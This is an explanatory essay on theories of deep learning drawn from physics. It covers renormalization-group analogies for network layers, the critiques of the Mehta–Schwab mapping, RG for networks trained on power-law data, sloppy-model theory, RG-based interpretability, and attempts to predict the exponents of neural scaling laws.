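Theories of training depend much more on design details such as the choice of optimizer. The conservation laws of gradient flow mostly disappear under a simplified version of Adam. Simon and colleagues list as an open question why Adam and Muon outperform SGD on large language models. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), theorists extended the μP framework to Adam only in 2023, eight years after Adam's publication.

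However, optimizers may change less quickly than this worry suggests. The 2025 and 2026 tests of μP both used AdamW, which dates from 2019. Some reasoning also still applies when the optimizer changes. For the hidden layers of a linear network, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* gives a learning rate that does not depend on the width n under gradient descent and is proportional to 1/n under Adam. The rules differ because the two optimizers take steps of different sizes, but both follow from calculating how n small changes add up.

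*Quick Paper Review* correctly objects that toy models are enough to derive such rules. But a short derivation is an advantage when designs keep changing, because engineers can repeat it for the next one. The published recipes that use μP are evidence that at least this one method has been useful for large language models, although *Quick Paper Review* reports engineers saying that academic theories of this kind have not been.

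## Network layers as steps of the renormalization group

Physicists have proposed a reason why having many layers helps a neural network. In many image networks, early layers respond to edges and later layers to larger shapes. The renormalization group (RG) also proceeds in steps from fine detail to large structures, so each layer may perform one RG step. If so, physicists could use what they know about RG to work out which features of the data matter and how engineers should arrange the layers.

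### A chain of spins

Take a long row of spins, each +1 or −1, in which every spin interacts only with its two neighbors. In equilibrium, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K · (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …))

where the coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. The larger K is, the more often neighbors align.

Suppose we want to describe only the odd-numbered spins. Spin 2 appears in the factor exp(K s₂(s₁ + s₃)), and adding up this factor for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 removes it from the description. The sum is 2cosh(2K) if s₁ and s₃ are equal and 2 if they are opposite. A direct coupling K′ between spins 1 and 3 would favor equal spins by a factor of exp(2K′), so it has the same effect if exp(2K′) = cosh(2K). This is equivalent to

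tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

For K = 1, tanh K is 0.76 and its square is 0.58, so K′ is about 0.66. The coupling is weaker because spins 1 and 3 influence each other only through spin 2.

The remaining spins are now twice as far apart. Rescaling, the next part of an RG step, makes this new distance the unit of length. The chain then has the same form as the original but a different coupling, so the same rule applies again. Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls over four steps to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The remaining spins are then 16 original spacings apart and almost independent.

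A fixed point is a coupling that the rule leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite K, where they all align. Near infinite K, exp(−2K) doubles at each step, so at any temperature above zero, repeated steps move the chain away from perfect alignment and toward K = 0. A two-dimensional grid of spins has another fixed point, which corresponds to its critical temperature. Repeated steps move a slightly hotter grid toward disorder and a slightly cooler one toward alignment.

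The energy of a more complicated system has many terms, and RG changes all their coefficients. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give an example with images whose brightness varies randomly from point to point. The energy contains the squared brightness, the squared slope of the brightness, the squared second derivative and so on. One RG step replaces each block of b × b pixels by its average and rescales, which multiplies the coefficient of the term with i derivatives by b^(2−2i). For 2 × 2 blocks this gives:

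| Term | Factor per step | Factor after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared brightness | 4 | 1,024 |
| Squared slope | 1 | 1 |
| Squared second derivative | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |

Terms that grow are called relevant, and terms that shrink are called irrelevant. Lin and colleagues also count the squared slope as relevant, but physicists usually call a term with a factor of 1 marginal. Only the first few terms affect the image at large scales, however many the energy starts with. RG explains in the same way why fluids and magnets with very different atoms share the exponent β near their critical points.

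### The mapping of Mehta and Schwab

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) makes the best-known case that layers perform RG. Its networks are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect. Each combination of visible and hidden values has an energy E_RBM(v, h) and a probability proportional to exp(−E_RBM). Training is unsupervised, meaning the data have no labels, and adjusts the weights until the visible units have nearly the same distribution as the data. The hidden values then serve as data for the next RBM in the stack.

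Mehta and Schwab matched this procedure to an RG scheme by the physicist Leo Kadanoff. His scheme starts from spins v with energy E(v), at a temperature of one, and adds a smaller set of spins h. A function A(v, h) couples the two sets. Summing over the original spins gives an energy E′ for the new ones:

exp(−E′(h)) = the sum over v of exp(A(v, h) − E(v))

The step is exact if adding the new spins does not disturb the old ones, which requires

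the sum over h of exp(A(v, h)) = 1, for every v

The mapping sets A(v, h) = E(v) − E_RBM(v, h). E(v) then cancels in the first equation, and E′ becomes the energy that describes the RBM's hidden units. The second equation now requires the RBM to reproduce the data distribution perfectly.

The mapping is exact only for an RBM that has learned without error, and Mehta and Schwab note that an RBM with too few hidden units cannot match every distribution. For imperfect RBMs, the two procedures differ. Kadanoff's scheme adjusts A to keep the free energy nearly the same, whereas RBM training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's distribution is from that of the data.

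*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) constructs examples that satisfy the equations but neither perform RG nor come from an RBM. To see how this is possible, suppose the new spins are m fair coin tosses, independent of the magnet. Then exp(A) is 2^(−m) for every v and h, and its sum over h is 1, as an exact step requires, even though the coins contain no information about the magnet. The equations require only that h depend on v by some rule, which may be random and need not keep large structures and discard small ones. The mapping is therefore a purely formal analogy of the kind Fraser describes.

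Mehta and Schwab also trained a network on tens of thousands of spin arrangements from a 40 × 40 grid, sampled at slightly above the critical temperature. Its layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. The architecture did not encode which spins were neighbors, yet each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of the grid, and the patches grew from layer to layer. The 25 units in the top layer were enough to reconstruct an arrangement's rough appearance.

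The patches have a simpler explanation than RG, although they look like Kadanoff's blocks. Training included a penalty that pushed weights toward zero, and Mehta and Schwab chose its strength to keep the network from connecting every unit to every other. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so a hidden unit limited to a few connections works best when they go to neighboring spins. The experiment did not compare the couplings between hidden units with those that RG predicts for each layer, which would be a sharper test.

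### What decides which information to discard

Lin and Tegmark objected in the first version of their paper that the mapping was invalid. They constructed a transformation that preserves the free energy but not the probabilities of the original spins. For example, suppose the factors exp(−E) for a single spin are 3 for up and 1 for down. Changing both to 2 keeps the total at 4, so the free energy stays the same, but the probability of up falls from 75% to 50%.

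Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agree that preserving the free energy is not enough, but reply that their mapping uses the stricter condition, in which the sum over h equals 1 for every v, and that the counterexample violates it. They add that a typo in their 2014 paper, which presented the two conditions as equivalent, may have contributed to the misunderstanding. Their reply answers this counterexample but not the coins, which also satisfy the stricter condition.

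Lin and colleagues also object that RG has little to do with unsupervised learning, because a physicist must first specify which features to keep. Schwab and Mehta's comment explicitly leaves this objection aside. Suppose someone knows the position and momentum of every particle in a liquid. Temperature is nearly all that matters for whether the liquid will burn a finger, but it would be useless for many other questions. Lin and colleagues therefore call RG a special case of supervised learning. Mehta and Schwab had restricted their claim to unsupervised training, and had noted that in classification the task decides what is relevant.

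RG uses no labels, so "supervised" describes it only loosely, but the objection identifies a real difference. A magnet could have tightly bound pairs of spins that almost always agree, along with a faint pattern that extends across the whole magnet. An RBM has no direct connections between visible units, so it needs hidden units to represent the pairs. If it has few hidden units, it will tend to use them for the pairs, which account for most of the correlation in the data, and may miss the faint pattern. RG keeps the faint pattern and discards the agreement within pairs, because that agreement has no effect at large distances.

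### Tests on Ising data

The Ising model of a magnet is a good test case because physicists know what RG does to it. *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (Iso, Shiba and Yokoo, 2018) starts from the idea that a network's depth reflects a hierarchy of features in its data. De Mello Koch and colleagues report that earlier studies used a trained RBM's weights to generate a sequence of patterns, called an RBM flow, and that the results suggested a close relation to RG.

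Earlier studies had compared averages over whole patterns. De Mello Koch and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, the correlation between spins at different distances. In the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, this correlation falls as the distance to the power −1/4, so doubling the distance lowers it by 16%. The correlations in patterns from the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) agreed with those from the renormalization group (RG) at the largest scales but differed at short distances. Correlations between the RBM's visible and hidden units also resembled those of an RG step, but the temperature of the patterns did not change as it does under RG.

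The disagreement about temperature matters more than the agreement at large scales, because RG is supposed to predict how temperature changes from step to step. A network could reproduce long-distance correlations just by learning the statistics of its training data. The comparison is also mostly between one layer and one RG step, so it can't show what a deep stack of layers does.

*A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023) made the direct comparison that was missing in 2014. It first carried out RG on the two-dimensional model and checked the result by calculating ν, the exponent that describes how fast the correlation length grows near the critical temperature. When it then trained RBMs layer by layer, the hidden units again formed blocks, but the weights were quantitatively inconsistent with RG. For the one-dimensional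 chain, it used Adam with a different loss, based on the correlation length, and recovered the known RG flow. Gradient-based training can therefore find an RG transformation if the loss is designed to produce one, but the usual RBM loss is not.

*Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (Gong and Xia, 2022) makes a more ambitious claim. Gong and Xia prove that as training proceeds, a coupling that they define for the network's outputs approaches zero, the stable fixed point of the spin chain. But the proof assumes that the optimal weights are all zero. A network with zero weights gives the same output for every input, so it extracts no features. The proof also lets them choose a function of time that absorbs the rest of the free energy, which gives the limit they need. And the steps of their RG are moments in training, so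 the theorem would not show that layers act as RG steps even if its assumption were realistic.

### What depth lacks as a scale

An RG step merges neighboring spins, but a fully connected layer has no information about which inputs are neighbors. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't affect how well a fully connected network learns from random initial weights, but merging adjacent pixels then no longer produces a coarser picture. Convolutional layers do combine neighbors. A transformer's attention layers can combine tokens from opposite ends of a text, and the number of positions usually stays the same from the first layer to the last, so nothing corresponds to the doubling of the distance between spins. RBMs don't have to shrink their input either, and Mehta and Schwab mention that hidden layers larger than the visible layer are common.

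Each layer also has its own weights. Kenway (2018), in *Vulnerability of Deep Learning*, points out that each layer may therefore perform a different transformation, while every RG step for a magnet changes the length scale by the same amount. Much of RG's power comes from repeating the same transformation. In the two-dimensional Ising model, each doubling of the length scale doubles a small deviation from the critical temperature. Physicists use that factor to calculate the critical exponent ν, as log 2/log 2 = 1. If three layers of a network multiply a small deviation by 2, 0.5 and 3, together they multiply it by 3, but those factors don't define an exponent or predict what a fourth layer would do.

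Some calculations still work when a network's layers don't repeat the same transformation. Kenway proposes using RG to find inputs that a network would misclassify after a tiny change. He assumes that a well-trained deep network approaches a separate fixed point for each output, and he looks for relevant directions, in which small changes grow from layer to layer. A change that grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer is about 3,300 times larger after 20 layers. If the layers differ, one can still use the chain rule to multiply their effects together. So one can calculate a particular network's sensitivity without the analogy with RG, but any conclusion about networks that share a fixed point depends on it.

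The repetition is also present before training, because theorists usually draw the weights of every layer from the same distribution. Consider a wide linear network with n neurons per layer and independent random weights of mean zero and variance s/n. Each layer multiplies the average squared activity by s, so this is a genuine flow with the same factor at each step. Over 50 layers, the average squared activity grows 117-fold if s = 1.1, almost vanishes if s = 0.9, and stays constant if s = 1. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay on physics methods for interpreting networks, describes how the book *Principles of Deep Learning Theory* develops a similar idea for nonlinear networks, with corrections controlled by the ratio of depth to width. Treating depth as a scale is therefore a workable fix for random networks, but training then gives the layers different statistics. The essay counts at least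 three scales in a network (its width, its depth and some scale in the data) and leaves open what would make interactions between neurons local.

A classifier also has to keep whatever information its labels depend on, which can include the fine detail that RG discards to describe large-scale behavior. For example, averaging over 2 × 2 blocks turns a checkerboard of single black and white pixels into a uniform gray square, so after one RG step a classifier can't tell the checkerboard from a square that was gray to begin with. Averaging can also erase a hairline fracture in an X-ray. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the main question is how networks find functions that recognize objects the size of dogs from input at the size of pixels. The difference in scale between pixels and objects does not explain which of the many possible functions training will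 find.

Lin and colleagues explain depth differently, proposing that layers reverse the steps that produced the data. In their simplified example, the choice of cat or dog determines the animal's color, shape and posture, which in turn determine an image. The animal is then resized and moved, and a random background is added. A network can undo these steps in reverse order, and they prove that doing so one step at a time need not lose any further information about the animal. The network removes the background first, although the background may be larger than the cat, so this order does not run from small structures to large ones.

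This account also explains why a deep network can need fewer neurons than a shallow one. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying 32 numbers takes about 160 neurons in a deep network but more than 4 billion in a network with a single hidden layer. Neither result depends on RG. Lin and colleagues suggest that a more general version of RG could replace the change of scale with another transformation, but leave open whether it would provide any concrete insight into learning algorithms.

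### Networks that perform RG on physical systems

The obstacles mostly disappear when physicists use a network as a tool for RG. A magnet has real distances and neighbors, which physicists can build into the network's design. They can also choose a loss that keeps large-scale information. Finding good coarse variables is often the hard part of RG, and training can help with it.

*The Autodidactic Universe* (2021) describes one criterion, which is to choose for each small cell of the system the variable most correlated with everything outside the cell. A modified RBM can search for this variable. In the magnet with bound pairs, if each pair lies within a cell, the chosen variable leaves out the agreement between the two spins and retains their contribution to the faint pattern, as RG should. The modified RBM's loss provides the preference for large scales that ordinary RBM training lacks.

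*Neural Network Renormalization Group* (2018) avoids losing information by using a reversible, hierarchical network, so the original spins can always be recovered from the new variables. The review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) reports that this method found nearly independent collective variables for the Ising model and used them to speed up Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random spin arrangements from the equilibrium distribution. The speedup is useful near the critical temperature, where large patches of aligned spins change very slowly if a simulation flips one spin at a time.

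These methods still take skill to apply. *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020), citing work by Koch-Janusz and Ringel, states that practical ways to get good results from the link between RG and deep learning are not readily available. But physicists can at least tell when a network has failed. Before applying it to an unsolved magnet, they can run it on the two-dimensional Ising model and check whether it gives the known critical temperature and ν = 1.

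## Power-law data and the missing gap between scales

At its critical temperature, the two-dimensional Ising model contains aligned patches of every size, from a few spins to nearly the whole grid. The renormalization group (RG) works on this model even though no gap separates fine detail from large-scale behavior. Language and images also have structure at many sizes, so the lack of a gap cannot by itself stop RG from working on networks. The missing gap does cause problems for simpler methods, and networks may not meet RG's other requirements.

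### Scale separation and RG

Air molecules travel about 70 nanometers between collisions, and the shortest audible sound wave is about 250,000 times longer. Physicists can therefore describe sound by the air's pressure, density and velocity and ignore the individual molecules. Theories that drop all the fine detail at once usually rely on this kind of gap between scales, called scale separation.

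RG instead removes a little detail at a time and records its effect on what remains, as the coupling K′ did for the chain of spins. This works without a gap, but it requires an order for removing detail. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing this order as choosing a notion of resolution, such as distance or momentum. The paper adds that RG also relies on some notion of locality, meaning that each part interacts mainly with nearby parts.

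Locality keeps the description simple because removing spin 2 from the chain creates a coupling only between spins 1 and 3. If every spin interacted with every other, removing spin 2 would alter the couplings among all the remaining spins, and every pair of them would be equally close.

### Ordering patterns by eigenvalue

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, found an ordering that does not depend on layers or on distances between pixels. They start from Ringel's earlier calculation, in which a very wide network learns independent patterns under Langevin training, and they call a pattern's variance among random networks its eigenvalue λ. With P training examples and noise κ, which plays the part of temperature, a pattern of size f has the energy

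f²/(2λ) + P(f − y)²/(2κ)

where y is the size of that pattern in the correct answer. The first term favors small f, and the second pulls f toward y. The energy is lowest at Ringel's learned fraction, which in these symbols is λ/(λ + κ/P).

In many datasets, the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank k. The table shows the learned fractions for λ = 1/k².

| Pattern k | Learned at P/κ = 10,000 | Learned at P/κ = 1,000,000 |
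|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 50 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 200 | 20% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 20% |

The change from learned to unlearned patterns is gradual. At P/κ = 10,000, the learned fractions of all the patterns add up to about 157, and keeping only the first 100 patterns would leave out half of this total. If instead the first 100 eigenvalues were 1 and all the others 10⁻⁸, the network would learn 99.99% of each of the first 100 patterns and 0.01% of each of the others, and the same cutoff would do no harm.

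The power law leaves no gap between scales, but the table also shows that a hundred times as much data moves the whole curve to patterns with ten times the rank without changing its shape. Magnets behave similarly. A ripple with k waves across a magnet has an energy proportional to k² plus a constant, which shrinks to zero at the critical temperature. For λ = 1/k², the energy of a network's patterns has the same form, with P/κ as the constant. The rank k therefore corresponds to the wave number, which physicists often use to order scales in RG.

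An RG step removes the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues and rescales. Suppose it drops the weaker half of the list and doubles the rank of every remaining pattern, so that the list is as long as before. The half-learned pattern then moves from rank 100 to rank 200, and P/κ must rise from 10,000 to 40,000 to keep the learned fractions the same.

### What happens when patterns interact

So far the patterns are independent, so removing some has no effect on the rest. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a weak interaction of strength U, which can represent a network of finite width or a loss with an extra fourth-power term. Under assumptions about the patterns that they checked numerically, the extra energy is

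PU · [the sum of (f − y)² over all patterns]²

Let S be the part of the sum that comes from the patterns we keep, and R the part from those we remove. The square of the sum is S² + 2RS + R². If R hardly fluctuates, 2RS has the same form as the pull toward the correct answer, so the remaining patterns behave as if 1/κ had risen by 4UR. With U = 0.05 and R = 0.5, the effective noise κ drops from 4 to about 2.9. RG can leave out patterns that matter because the change in effective noise accounts for their effect.

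The interaction is also not local, because the product RS multiplies the error on every removed pattern by the error on every kept one, however far apart their ranks are. Equivalently, the network's error on one input affects the energy of its error on any other, even if the two inputs are dissimilar. In a magnet that is the same everywhere, four ripples interact only if their wave numbers add up to zero, but no such rule limits which of the network's patterns interact.

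In standard RG, each step multiplies an interaction by the rescaling factor raised to a fixed power, called the scaling dimension. The network's interaction has no single scaling dimension, because its patterns form a discrete list. In a large magnet, the possible wave numbers are so close together that physicists can replace sums over them with integrals. In the network, doubling the ranks leaves only even ones, and the missing ranks affect some contributions but not others. The average error changes smoothly from one pattern to the next, so an integral approximates its contribution well. Random fluctuations in different patterns are independent, so each fluctuation pairs only with itself, and the contribution from this pairing is smaller by the rescaling factor.

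Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the scaling dimension with a scaling interval, whose ends give the slowest and fastest growth. Suppose λ = 1/k² and the squared pattern sizes in the correct answer fall as 1/k³. The interval for U then runs from 3 to 4, so dropping half the patterns multiplies the interaction's effects by between 8 and 16. An interaction is relevant if its whole interval is above zero and irrelevant if its whole interval is below zero. If the interval contains zero, its ends do not determine whether the interaction is relevant.

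This repairs the method, but the result is less useful than in physics. RG simplifies the description of a magnet because most possible terms in its energy are irrelevant at large scales. In the network theory, nearly every interaction is relevant. A term is irrelevant only if it contains inverse eigenvalues, which suppress its effect on the strongest patterns.

### The universality that survives

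More data weakens the interactions. RG stops at the half-learned pattern, which lies further down the list when there are more examples, so the interaction has fewer steps in which to grow. Two networks that differ noticeably when data are scarce therefore become more alike as P increases, and both approach the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. Peraza Coppola and colleagues compare this to asymptotic freedom in particle physics, where the force between quarks weakens at high energy.

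This is a weaker kind of universality than magnets and fluids share. Their common exponent of 0.33 comes from a fixed point at which the interactions remain strong, and a theory that ignores fluctuations gives 0.5 instead. The network equations have no such fixed point because they change with the scale. The only exponents that remain at large P are those of the Gaussian process. Theorists can calculate these without RG and use RG to add the corrections.

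These corrections can still matter with large amounts of data. In the main numerical example of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, the eigenvalues fall as k^(−1.2) and the squared pattern sizes in the correct answer fall as k^(−1.3). By their formulas, the loss eventually falls as P^(−1/6), where P is the amount of data, and the slowest correction falls as P^(−1/3). Relative to the loss, the correction therefore falls as P^(−1/6), so a million times as much data reduces its relative size only tenfold.

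They tested the theory in simulations of Langevin training, some of which ran for 50 million steps. RG predicted the average error on each pattern better than either the Gaussian process or a simple first-order correction, and its predictions were least accurate near the half-learned pattern. They also cut the training set from 1,000 examples to 500, which raised the average errors. When they adjusted κ and U according to RG, the smaller system matched the larger one on the first 500 patterns.

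The transfer works only because the noise is strong. In this regime, the theory gives the same value for training loss and test loss, so it cannot describe overfitting. It also requires weak interactions, equilibrium, and power laws in both the eigenvalues and the correct answer. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave the comparison with real networks to future work, so the agreement so far shows only that their approximations are good within the model.

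### Simplifying without scale separation

The approach of *Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which Dan Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin developed, relies on a small ratio of depth to width. The random linear network with n neurons per layer shows why. Even when its layers preserve the average squared activity, each one multiplies the actual value by a random factor with a relative variance of 2/n. After L layers, the relative variance is

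(1 + 2/n)^L − 1 ≈ 2L/n

With 1,000 neurons per layer, it is about 2% after 10 layers, so theorists can treat the fluctuations as a small correction. After 1,000 layers, it is more than 600%, and that approximation fails.

The ratio of depth to width is small in many language models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) calculates from the losses of DeepMind's Chinchilla models that the best width is about 64 times the depth, and several other model families have similar shapes. But we can't infer anything about the data from a small ratio. *Renormalization Redux* argues, in the discussion below it, that AI systems should not be thought of as nearly Gaussian, because Gaussian models capture only correlations. It describes the ability of such models to learn MNIST as an accident.

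Sloppy-model theory, developed by Benjamin Machta, James Sethna and others, is a way to find combinations of parameters that barely affect a model's predictions. For example, suppose a model predicts e^(−at) + e^(−bt), with a = b = 1.1. At t = 1, raising both parameters by 0.1 lowers the prediction by 0.063, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes it by only 0.003. An experimenter can therefore measure a + b fairly well but can hardly measure a − b, and a model with one parameter would fit almost as well.

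For larger models, theorists calculate a matrix that measures how strongly each combination of parameters affects the predictions. For squared error near a perfect fit, this matrix is proportional to the curvature matrix H. In a typical sloppy model, the matrix's eigenvalues span many powers of ten without a gap. A few combinations still determine most of the measurable behavior, so theorists can reduce the number of parameters without scale separation or locality.

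Sloppy-model theory and RG agree in some physical systems, including the Ising model. If an experimenter can see only coarse features, the parameter combinations that are irrelevant under RG become hard to measure. Sloppy-model theory also applies where there is no natural order of scales, which makes it attractive for networks. Trained networks partly fit the theory, since most eigenvalues of H are close to zero and a few are much larger. However, H describes only one set of weights and one set of predictions, so it doesn't show how the important combinations change as the dataset grows. The RG equations of Peraza Coppola and colleagues do show this.

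### Renormalization for interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues want to use RG for interpretability, which means working out what a trained network's internal parts do. They argue that interpretability tools already leave out detail, usually without any guarantee that it is unimportant, and that physicists have well-developed methods for deciding what to leave out. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense.

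One example from Greenspan and colleagues is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into a list of features, ideally ones people can understand. A longer list can split one feature for scientists into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The length of the list therefore acts as a kind of resolution, but engineers choose it. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the length should match the finest scale at which the network has learned any structure. They treat scale separation as something to test for in each case.

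The clearest ordering of scales has been found in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. Heavy noise hides everything except the overall composition, and textures appear as the noise decreases. Language models have several candidate scales, including the length of context and the eigenvalues of patterns, and these need not agree.

Greenspan and colleagues cite gaps among eigenvalues, and directions in which activity hardly varies, as evidence that networks treat many directions as unimportant. Such gaps make a cutoff easy to justify, but power-law data may not have them. If the squared sizes of patterns fall as k^(−1.3), their total beyond a cutoff K falls only as K^(−0.3), so making the discarded part ten times smaller would require keeping about 2,000 times as many patterns. Guaranteeing that the cutoff works would then require calculating the effect of the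 discarded patterns, as RG does. So far, theorists can do this only for much simpler networks.

A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* raised a different objection. Suppose we had a complete chemical record of a tiger, divided into tiny cubes in random order. Averaging over the cubes might reveal the tiger's overall thermodynamics, but it might never reveal its organs. A trained network may also have specialized parts that averaging would destroy. The reply compares the network to a metal with impurities. Physicists can describe the nearest impurities one by one and treat the distant ones as statistical noise, so researchers might describe a few circuits in detail and average over the rest. This is reasonable, but it requires a way to tell which circuits are "near" a given behavior, which is again the problem of locality.

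### Predicting the exponents of scaling laws

As the number of training tokens P grows, a language model's loss approaches a minimum value, and the excess above that minimum falls roughly as a power of P. Engineers measure the exponent of this scaling law by training models of different sizes on different amounts of data. A theory of how networks learn from power-law data should be able to predict the exponent beforehand.

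Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They use two properties of text. First, the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−p). Second, the uncertainty about the next token falls toward a limit as the context grows, and with n tokens of context it is above that limit by an amount proportional to n^(−q).

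A correlation measured from P tokens has a random error of about 1/√P, so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which n^(−p) equals P^(−1/2). This distance is proportional to P^(1/(2p)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within this distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains there, which is proportional to

P^(−q/(2p))

The two datasets were TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

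| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, p | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Decay of uncertainty, q | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent, q/(2p) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Reduction in excess loss from ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

Cagnetta and colleagues found that the predictions agreed with the losses of small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models over most of the range they tested. The theory also predicts how much data a model needs before it can use context of a given length. When they rescaled the learning curves for different context lengths using this prediction, the curves fell onto a single curve.

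Cagnetta and colleagues obtained q from the losses of trained models, because counting how often each long sequence of tokens occurs would take an impossible amount of text. The prediction is therefore not entirely made in advance. Several kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that q is a property of the text, but measuring it still requires training at least one good model. The tests also reached correlations over only a few tens of tokens, whereas current language models can use contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent could change with more data.

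Liu and Gore argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. They propose that the excess loss is the sum of three terms, one inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, one to the width and one to the depth. They trace the cube root to the softmax function, which makes gradients shrink as a model becomes confident. The width term comes from interference between features that share too few dimensions, and the depth term from layers that average out each other's errors. In their view, the data change only the terms' coefficients, much as different fluids have different critical temperatures but share an exponent.

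Liu and Gore's theory implies that, for models of the best shape and size, the excess loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of computation, so halving it takes 64 times as much computation. When they fitted the time exponent freely to four Pythia language models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for width and depth in these models is weaker. Much of the other support comes from agreement with older measurements, which is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. One such measurement is the Chinchilla data exponent, which the original study put at 0.28 and a reanalysis at 0.37.

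An exponent of 1/3 is about twice what Cagnetta and colleagues predict. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right, with the statistics of language controlling early training and the softmax controlling later training. Testing this would require training models on texts with very different correlations, for long enough to reach the later stage. TinyStories and WikiText are too similar for this test, since their predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 times the combined uncertainty.

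Simpler models allow exact calculations. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each token only from the previous one, and whose limited width restricts what it can represent. The paper derives how the model's loss depends on its width, the vocabulary size and the exponent of Zipf's law, and the derived curves closely match experiments on real text. Even so, it describes first-principles explanations of scaling laws as limited "even in simple settings". *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists deep architectures among the cases that theory does not yet cover, and calls for theories of how the exponents depend on the training algorithm.

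For large models, engineers still fit formulas to small training runs and extrapolate. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data, makes systematic errors when data are scarce or when a model trains on far more data than usual for its size. Adding an exponent that links the two terms reduced the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Liu and Gore also add separate terms, but they expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models. The new exponent also comes from fitting, and neither theory predicts its value.
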